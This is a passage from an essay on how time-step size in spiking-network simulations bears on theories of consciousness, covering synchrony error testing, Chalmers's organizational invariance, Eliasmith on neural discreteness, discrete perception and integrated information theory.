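Zemliak, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure*, kept the two criteria separate in practice, though they may not have thought of them in these terms. They simulated a patch of visual cortex with a step of 0.005 ms, then reduced the spike trains to a resolution of 0.5 ms, a hundred times coarser, to measure synchrony.

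Zemliak and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons fire more synchronously when the lines in an image seem to belong together. They interpret such synchrony as a sign that the image is familiar, not as binding. Their model contained Izhikevich neurons that excited one another, most strongly if they responded to nearby places and similar orientations. Their measure of synchrony has the same form as Σ but uses spikes instead of voltages. They first smoothed each spike train with an exponential curve that decays over 3 ms, and they note that related studies use time scales from 1 to 10 ms.

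Their step is 600 times shorter than this window, possibly because the model's fastest process required it. After each spike, a synapse releases transmitter in a pulse that apparently lasts 0.02 ms, or four steps. A step of 0.1 ms would have been five times as long as the pulse. This is another reason why a theory's window does not determine the step. The simulation has to resolve the fastest process in the model, even if that process is irrelevant to the theory.

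A simulation with a fine step can still contain other timing grids. The external input consisted of random spikes at 40 Hz with a resolution of 0.5 ms. If all these spikes fell on one shared grid, any two neurons would receive input at exactly the same moment about 0.8 times a second by chance. This would affect all images alike, so it would distort the absolute level of synchrony more than comparisons between images.

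The results show that the same simulation can be accurate enough for one question about synchrony and too inaccurate for another. The median synchrony between the neurons of two line segments was 0.28 when the segments had the same orientation and 0.20 when they were at right angles. An error of 0.01 would not hide that difference. But for two lines that crossed at right angles, synchrony was 0.306 between segments of the same line and 0.299 between segments of different lines. An error of 0.01 could hide this difference of 0.007, unless the error was the same in both cases.

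Step sizes vary widely in other studies. *A canonical neural mechanism for behavioral variability* reports synchrony measured in a simulation with a step of 0.1 ms and interpolated spike times, with runs repeated at smaller steps to check the results. *The emergence of synchrony in networks of mutually inferring neurons* describes a network of 16 neurons that advances in time bins of about 2 ms, 400 times as long as the steps of Zemliak and colleagues. That model is defined in discrete time, so there is no continuous solution from which the simulation could deviate, and the dynamical criterion does not apply to the program. One can only ask whether the model describes a brain well.

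### How to test a step

Neither the theory nor common practice determines the step size, so a modeller has to find it by experiment. Linssen and Koene recommend comparing versions of an emulation that differ only in settings such as the time step. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest keeping a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and testing how far one can depart from it before the effects are noticeable. For a timing-based theory, these ideas lead to the following procedure.

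1. Choose the measure that the theory itself cares about, such as the contrast in gamma synchrony between one object and two, or neural complexity. Decide beforehand how large an error would change the theory's verdict.
2. Hold everything else constant in physical units. Delays and refractory periods should be the same number of milliseconds in every run, each synapse should deliver the same charge, and the external spikes should arrive at the same times.
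3. Run the network with steps of h, h/2 and h/4, and repeat each run with many different random inputs.
4. Run it again with off-grid spikes. If the neurons have no exact solution, use an accurate solver with interpolated spike times and a very short step.
5. Accept a step only if halving it no longer changes the measure by more than the error chosen at the start, and if the result agrees with the off-grid run.

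If each incoming spike injects current for exactly one step, as in the network of Aguilar-Velázquez and Guzmán-Vargas, someone who halves the step has to double the weights to avoid comparing two different networks.

With runs at three steps, the modeller can also use the first two to predict the third. If the error is proportional to the step, the change from h to h/2 equals the error that remains at h/2. Suppose Σ is 0.30 with a step of 0.1 ms and 0.27 with a step of 0.05 ms. The exact value should then be about 0.24, and a step of 0.025 ms should give 0.255. If the third run and the off-grid run match these values, the modeller understands the error and can say how short the step must be. Otherwise, the error is not yet shrinking in proportion to the step, and agreement between any two steps may be a coincidence, as it was for the pair of neurons that drifted apart at similar speeds with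 steps of 0.1 and 1/32 ms.

Chance variation between runs limits how small a change one can detect. If Σ had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, detecting a change of 0.007, the smallest effect Zemliak and colleagues reported, would take about 400 runs at each step size. Using the same random input for each step size helps only briefly in a chaotic network, because the runs soon diverge.

Halving the step roughly doubles the computation, so running a simulation at h, h/2 and h/4 takes about seven times as much as running it at h alone, not counting repeat runs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking model of a whole human brain with a step of 1 ms would need 10¹⁸ operations a second to run in real time. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, a step of 0.005 ms would need 200 times as many.

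Testing a small piece of the network and using the same step for the rest is reasonable for synchrony within the piece. It is riskier for gamma-band binding, which depends on synchrony between distant areas, and for the dynamic core, whose borders can't be found from inside one region. For those theories, the test has to include the long-range connections, even if the modeller uses fewer neurons in each area to keep the simulation small enough to run. If the measure is still changing at the shortest step the computer can handle, no fixed step has passed the test, and the off-grid version is the one to use.

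## Whether continuity itself matters to consciousness

Whether a shorter time step can ever satisfy a theory of consciousness depends on the kind of condition the theory sets. Suppose a theory requires a neuron's voltage to stay within 0.01 mV of a certain curve between spikes. In the earlier examples, the voltage of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron rises by at most 2.3 mV per millisecond. A program that updates this voltage every 0.004 ms and holds it constant between updates therefore stays within 0.0092 mV of the exact curve, which meets the condition.

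The same reasoning applies to any condition that tolerates small enough deviations from a brain's trajectory, which is the course of all its states through time. If the simulation's error shrinks with the time step, then some finite step meets the condition.

Suppose a theory of consciousness requires a neuron's voltage to change continuously. With a step of 0.004 ms, the simulated voltage jumps by up to 0.0092 mV at each update. A step a million times shorter makes the jumps about a million times smaller but doesn't remove them, so no step is short enough to meet the requirement.

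The small size of these jumps doesn't by itself show that they don't matter, because an approximation can come as close as one likes to the original and still lack one of its properties. For example, a staircase between opposite corners of a square with 1 m sides follows the diagonal more and more closely as its steps get smaller, but its total length is always 2 m, while the diagonal is about 1.41 m long.

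Chaos complicates the tolerant kind of condition but does not change the logic. No simulation follows a chaotic network's exact trajectory for long, so the condition has to either allow any trajectory the brain could have followed or apply to averages such as Σ.

No recording could confirm that a brain is exactly continuous. A device that samples a voltage every microsecond cannot distinguish a smooth rise from a thousand tiny jumps per microsecond. Some quantities in the brain may not be continuous at the smallest scale. Eliasmith (2000) notes in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* that charge is discrete at the quantum level, although neuroscientists treat it as continuous. In a neuron with a capacitance of 250 pF, one singly charged ion changes the voltage by about 6 × 10⁻⁷ mV. A defender of continuity can answer that the ion moves continuously across the membrane. The case that consciousness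 requires continuity therefore has to come from physical theory and philosophical argument.

### Whether anyone could show that continuity matters

Klatzmann and Doerig, in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that anyone who finds a difference between brains and computers must also show that it matters to consciousness. They are criticizing biological naturalism, the view that biology, not computation, is crucial to consciousness. The view that consciousness requires continuity differs slightly, since a machine that isn't alive could also change continuously, but most of their argument applies to it too.

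Biological naturalism can be divided into two types. On Type A, a machine could in principle do all the information processing that a brain does, but only the biological version would be conscious. For example, an electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can both work as an AND gate, and on Type A a physical difference like that could determine whether a system has experiences. On Type B, biology matters because it can do some information processing that nothing else can.

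Klatzmann and Doerig consider Type A untestable because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on behaviour, such as what people report. Suppose surgeons replace a crucial part of a patient's brain with a digital chip that processes information in an equivalent way. The patient behaves as before and still insists on being conscious. Type A implies that the patient's consciousness has changed or disappeared, but no experiment could detect this. Researchers have already implanted electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and evoked simple visual experiences, but they know this only because the patient reported them. A supporter of Type A could always doubt such reports.

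The claim that consciousness requires continuity can take either form. If a stepwise simulation could do and report everything a brain does, and would lack consciousness only because it runs in steps, the claim has the same problem as Type A. If continuity gives brains an ability that computers lack, the claim resembles Type B and can be tested. Its supporters then have to show that the ability exists and that consciousness depends on it.

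Chaos is the usual candidate for such an ability, because a digital computer cannot follow a chaotic system exactly. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that an attractor, the set of states to which a chaotic system keeps returning, constrains the system's behaviour, and that a digital model can leave the true path and still have the right long-run statistics. Climate models do this, and they capture the size, speed and formation of hurricanes. Anyone who thinks chaos is crucial to consciousness should explain why, given that it isn't crucial in this way to modelling hurricanes. One testable prediction would be that a person is conscious only when the brain is in a certain region of its attractor.

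The climate analogy supports digital simulation only if the simulation gets the statistics right. An attractor doesn't guarantee this, as the wrong synchrony in the noise-free network of 128 neurons showed.

Defenders of continuity can reply that an untestable claim can still be true, which Klatzmann and Doerig accept. The opposite claim is no easier to test, since identical reports cannot show that the simulation is conscious either. Another reply concerns the analogy. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, point out that a weather model can forecast a storm correctly without being one. Klatzmann and Doerig set aside the question of whether a simulated hurricane is wet, but the dispute over continuity is partly about whether consciousness is like wetness, which a simulation lacks, or like the hurricane's shape, which a simulation can reproduce.

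### A fine enough grain

Chalmers answers that consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects, whereas a storm, by definition, also needs wind and water. A computer that copies only the pattern therefore does not produce a storm. His principle of organizational invariance, set out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), holds that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has the same kind of experience.

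A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on input. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is able and disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine-grained enough for a brain.

Chalmers's main support is a thought experiment in which digital chips replace a person's neurons one by one. Each chip responds to incoming signals as its neuron would have, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon system has no experience, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way. Sudden disappearance would mean that replacing one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience. If experience fades, someone halfway through would sincerely describe a shirt as bright red while experiencing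 a dull pink, and would be wrong about nearly every experience despite reasoning correctly. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that experience stays the same throughout.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers allows that the brain may have continuous states and that a theory of computation could include them by using differential equations in place of steps. He doubts that this is necessary, because a discrete simulation can be as accurate as required. Mental functions are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage, since background noise would wash out such precision. If the brain is chaotic, the simulation may not produce what the brain would have done on a given occasion, but it can still produce something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. Chalmers says that a cognitive capacity that depends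 essentially on infinite precision would refute the argument.

This position does not justify a coarse time step. Suppose all the chips in the thought experiment share one clock with a step of 1 ms. This could make similar neurons fire together and change what the person does, and then the chips would no longer preserve the brain's organization. The argument applies only if the step is short enough to prevent this, or if the chips can send spikes between steps.

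Someone who thinks consciousness requires continuity can reject Chalmers's definition of the grain. He defines it as fine enough to fix behaviour, but the dispute is about whether two systems with the same behaviour can differ in experience. His thought experiment, in which chips replace a person's neurons, is meant to show that they can't. It relies on how odd it would be for a rational person to be so wrong about their own experience. A defender of continuity has to accept that oddness or explain why replacing neurons with chips that compute in discrete time steps would eventually change what the person says.

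A narrower reply is that organizational invariance is a conditional claim, as Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. It applies only to systems with the right organization, and leaves open whether the laws of nature allow anything except neurons and similar cells to have it. Chalmers also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the relevant times. A processor partway through an update may not meet this requirement, which brings back Fekete and Edelman's objection to mixed states.

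Chalmers imagines a small demon doing the work of each neuron. One demon at a time then takes over a neighbour's work, until a single demon maintains the whole pattern with marks on paper. He argues that the experience would survive each change and would belong to the whole system, not to the demon. A serial processor is like the last demon, since it updates stored voltages one after another, as the demon does its marks. Anyone who thinks simultaneous or continuous change is essential to consciousness will therefore object to the step at which one demon takes over another's work.

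### Noise and the precision of a spike

Eliasmith reaches a similar conclusion from the amount of information a spike can carry. He first defines discreteness relative to a scale, so that a system can be discrete at one scale and continuous at another. A system is discrete in time relative to a step Δt if its state stays constant during each interval of that length, apart from brief transitions. It is discrete in state relative to a step Δx if its settled states all lie at multiples of Δx.

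He then treats a spike train as a row of time bins, each with or without a spike. If a neuron fires r times a second, and the bins are short, one spike can carry at most about

log₂(e / (r · Δt)) bits

At 10 spikes a second, which he takes as the average rate for a common type of cortical cell, this gives 8.1 bits per spike for bins of 1 ms, 11.4 bits for 0.1 ms and 14.7 bits for 0.01 ms. Each tenfold reduction in bin size adds 3.3 bits, without limit. If the exact time of a spike mattered, each spike would carry infinite information, and the brain would be continuous in a way that no computer could match.

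Noise limits the precision of neural signals. A nerve fibre shifts the timing of spikes by a few microseconds over 10 cm. Synapses sometimes fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives, and the amount they release varies. Eliasmith cites work by Rieke and colleagues in which the efficiency of the neural code was highest with bins of 0.4 ms and fell with shorter ones. In *Discreteness and Relevance*, a later reply to a critic, he puts the precision of many neural systems at about 3 bits per spike. He concludes that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of about 1 ms.

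Eliasmith explains that he is claiming only that a discrete description can capture all the information processing in neurons, not that the process itself is discrete. His 1 ms figure is the resolution needed to read a spike train, and it does not show that 1 ms is a safe simulation step. A step fine enough to read a spike train can still lock simulated neurons together and so fail the dynamical criterion.

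The critic, Roman Poznanski, objected that chaotic systems usually degenerate when made discrete, settling into a fixed state or a repeating cycle and never recovering. Eliasmith answers that this happens in systems without noise, and that noise largely prevents it. In the earlier example, the doubling rule's sequence died out. If the program adds noise by putting a random digit in the place that each doubling leaves empty, the sequence never runs out and wanders over the whole range between 0 and 1, as the exact rule does from almost every starting point.

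One weakness in the original argument is that it treats spikes as all-or-none events. *Continuous Neural Spikes and Information Theory* (2020) reports evidence that the precise shape of a spike can change its effect, so that a spike is sometimes a continuous signal. This would add to the information in each spike but would not make it infinite, since noise limits the precision of voltages as well as times, as Eliasmith points out.

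Defenders of continuity have a stronger reply, that noise limits precision but not continuity, because a voltage that fluctuates unpredictably can still pass through every intermediate value. Eliasmith's argument assumes that cognition is information processing and that neurons encode the relevant information in spikes. That may well be the right way to explain memory or speech, but Fekete and Edelman's claim is about the physical states that make up an experience. A limit on how much information one neuron can send another does not settle what those states must be like.

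### Whether perception comes in steps

Some psychologists think that conscious perception is itself discrete. If they are right, the smooth flow of experience is a poor reason to require continuity in a machine. Their evidence includes illusions in which a later event changes how an earlier one looks. If a green disk appears briefly in one place and then a red disk appears in another, people see a single disk that moves and changes colour on the way. The brain has no information about the new colour until the second disk appears, so it must form the percept afterwards.

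In 2016, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski proposed a two-stage model in which the brain first analyses a stimulus unconsciously and almost continuously for up to 400 ms. When this analysis settles, all the features become conscious at once. The percept includes motion and duration as labels, just as it includes colour.

*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) criticizes this model. Its first author also wrote, with Edelman, the argument against simulated minds. Fekete and colleagues accept that perception lags behind events, but they argue that a sliding window would explain the lag equally well. This window combines the last few hundred milliseconds of input and updates its result continuously.

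Fekete and colleagues also doubt that the visual cortex can switch states fast enough. They used recordings from an awake monkey to estimate how the primary visual cortex responds to a brief stimulus, then calculated how it would respond to a signal that switches abruptly. At 2 switches a second, the predicted activity moved between distinct states. At 20 a second, which they consider a plausible rate for the perception of movement, it varied smoothly. They did not record the switching itself, and they acknowledge that a strongly non-linear system might behave differently from their linear prediction. Delays of up to 20 ms between directly connected areas would make it even harder for the whole visual system to switch at once. They propose that a percept is a trajectory through the brain's states rather than a state in which the brain comes to rest.

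Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that a sliding window predicts the wrong experience. The window would contain only the first disk, then both disks, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disk, then a moving one, then another still disk, but they see only the moving one. The speed of the visual cortex isn't an obstacle either, because a single brain state can represent a whole movement, so the brain doesn't need a new state for each position of the disk.

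*Spatiotemporal feature integration within discrete time windows provides evidence for discrete perception* (2018) reports an experiment that also counts against a simple sliding window. People viewed a stream of lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. A second offset, shown 330 ms after the first, merged with it but not with a third shown at 490 ms, although the second and third were much closer together in time and space. A continuously sliding window long enough to merge the first two should also have merged the last two. A later review, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?*, also favours the two-stage model.

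The two sides also disagree about what experience is. Fekete and colleagues argue that if one unchanging state encodes a movement, then either we don't really experience the movement, or our experience changes while the brain doesn't. Doerig and colleagues accept something close to the first option. They think the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. More data on illusions may not resolve this disagreement.

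Whether perception is discrete or continuous wouldn't settle what a simulation needs. In the two-stage model, the processing before each percept is nearly continuous, and the model's supporters don't claim that a clock could replace it. Percepts hundreds of milliseconds apart also don't much resemble time steps, since 400 ms contains 4,000 steps of 0.1 ms. If perception is continuous, a stepwise process might still produce it. Fekete and colleagues themselves note that one model of delayed perception could run continuously or in discrete updates at about 50 Hz.

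### Analog processes that no program can compute

A brain might also do something that a digital computer cannot even approximate. Shortening the time step would then fail for a different reason, because the error could not be made as small as required.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* treats the continuity objection as one that, if correct, would make digital consciousness impossible rather than merely difficult. It cites a result by Pour-El and Richards that discrete systems cannot compute the solutions of certain differential equations, although an analog device can. If the brain relied on a process governed by such equations, and consciousness depended on it, no digital computer could be conscious. The paper does not settle whether either condition holds. It also distinguishes this objection from the claim that being analog is necessary in itself, since the brain may simply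 use analog methods to carry out a function that a digital machine could also carry out.

The existence of such equations does not show that neurons obey them. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with constant input doesn't, since a computer can calculate its spike time of 10 ln(23/3) ms to any number of digits. Given enough precision, numerical solvers can also approximate solutions to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations as closely as required over a run of fixed length. Chalmers sees no evidence in current physics for uncomputable processes that would matter to cognition. A brain that used such a process would also have to protect it from noise.

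This objection is easier to test than the continuity requirement itself. Unlike that requirement, it implies that people can do something no program can match, and researchers could look for such an ability.

### Integrated information theory and the physical computer

Integrated information theory also implies that shortening the time step does not help, but for a reason that has little to do with continuity. The theory measures consciousness by Φ, which reflects how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Only physical parts count, so when a computer simulates a network, the theory applies to the processor and memory rather than to the simulated neurons.

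*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* describes three small systems, each made of three units that are either on or off. All three count eight inputs before producing an output and pass through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected differently. Two of the systems are integrated wholes, while the third splits into separate parts and has a Φ of zero. So according to integrated information theory, what a system computes does not determine whether it is conscious.

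According to the same source, Chalmers noted that a computer can implement the kind of abstract machine to which the theory assigns a non-zero Φ. Since the theory selects the level of description with the highest Φ, he asked why that level shouldn't be the simulated network. The answer is that the simulated neurons affect one another only through the underlying hardware, which keeps Φ low at every level. When neuron A excites neuron B in the brain, it does so through a physical connection between them. In the computer, the processor reads a number for A and later writes a number for B, using the same circuits for every pair of neurons.

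Shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.001 ms changes one number in the program and makes the processor repeat its loop a hundred times as often. Computing spike times between grid points adds some instructions. Neither change gives the processor new physical connections, so neither makes its causal structure more like a brain's, even if the simulated synchrony becomes perfectly accurate.

Integrated information theory conflicts with organizational invariance and is also open to the charge of untestability. A system in which signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, but it can reproduce any input-output function. According to the theory, such a system could therefore give the same reports as a conscious person and have no experience.

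Arvan and Maley report in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* that Tononi and Koch think a machine might need neuromorphic hardware, built on the brain's design principles, to have enough causal power to feel anything. That suggestion doesn't require the hardware to be continuous. A digital chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron might have more of that causal power than an analog circuit without loops.

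### Whether analog hardware would be enough

If any continuity were sufficient, an ordinary computer's transistors would already meet the requirement. Their output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, as Eliasmith points out, and engineers design them so that noise rarely interferes with treating each one as on or off. A continuity requirement therefore has to apply to the quantities that serve as the neurons' voltages in the emulation.

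Such a requirement is partly about representation. Arvan and Maley define analog representation as representing one magnitude by another, whether or not either is continuous. In a liquid thermometer, a higher temperature makes the column taller. In a digital one, the string "72" changes to "73", and neither string is larger than the other. A device that raised a column in small jumps would be analog by this definition, but it would not satisfy Fekete and Edelman. Arvan and Maley argue that if panpsychism is true, in the sense that consciousness or its precursors exist in the smallest parts of matter, digital machines may be unable to have coherent experiences. Their argument concerns magnitudes and would apply even to a digital neuromorphic machine.

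Engineers have built analog circuits that imitate parts of the nervous system. Eliasmith mentions artificial retinas and cochleas on chips that used much less power than digital ones and did 10 to 100 times as much computation in the same area. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* notes that an argument against digital consciousness does not rule out neuromorphic machines. Whether analog neurons on a chip would be enough depends on the theory:

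| View | Digital chip with time steps | Analog chip with continuous voltages |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational invariance | sufficient if accurate enough | sufficient if accurate enough |
| Integrated information theory | depends on the physical connections | depends on the physical connections |
| Buonomano | not sufficient | might be sufficient |
| Fekete and Edelman | not sufficient | continuous and analog, but must also be open |
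| Milinkovic and Aru | not sufficient | closer, but may lack fields and links between scales |
| Bishop and Nasuto | not sufficient | not sufficient without something like metabolism |

An analog chip would have no time grid, and so no artifactual synchrony caused by one, but it would not necessarily be more accurate. Eliasmith notes that analog computers are less accurate than digital ones and that their accuracy varies more. If the capacitor in an analog version of the example neuron were 1% too large, the neuron would fire every 20.57 ms instead of every 20.37 ms. That 0.2 ms error is twice the largest that rounding one interval to a 0.1 ms grid could cause. The digital simulation could therefore be the better emulation if consciousness needs only accurate timing. If consciousness needs continuity, the analog chip could be conscious despite its errors and the digital simulation could not,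 even if both gave the same answers to every question about what they felt.
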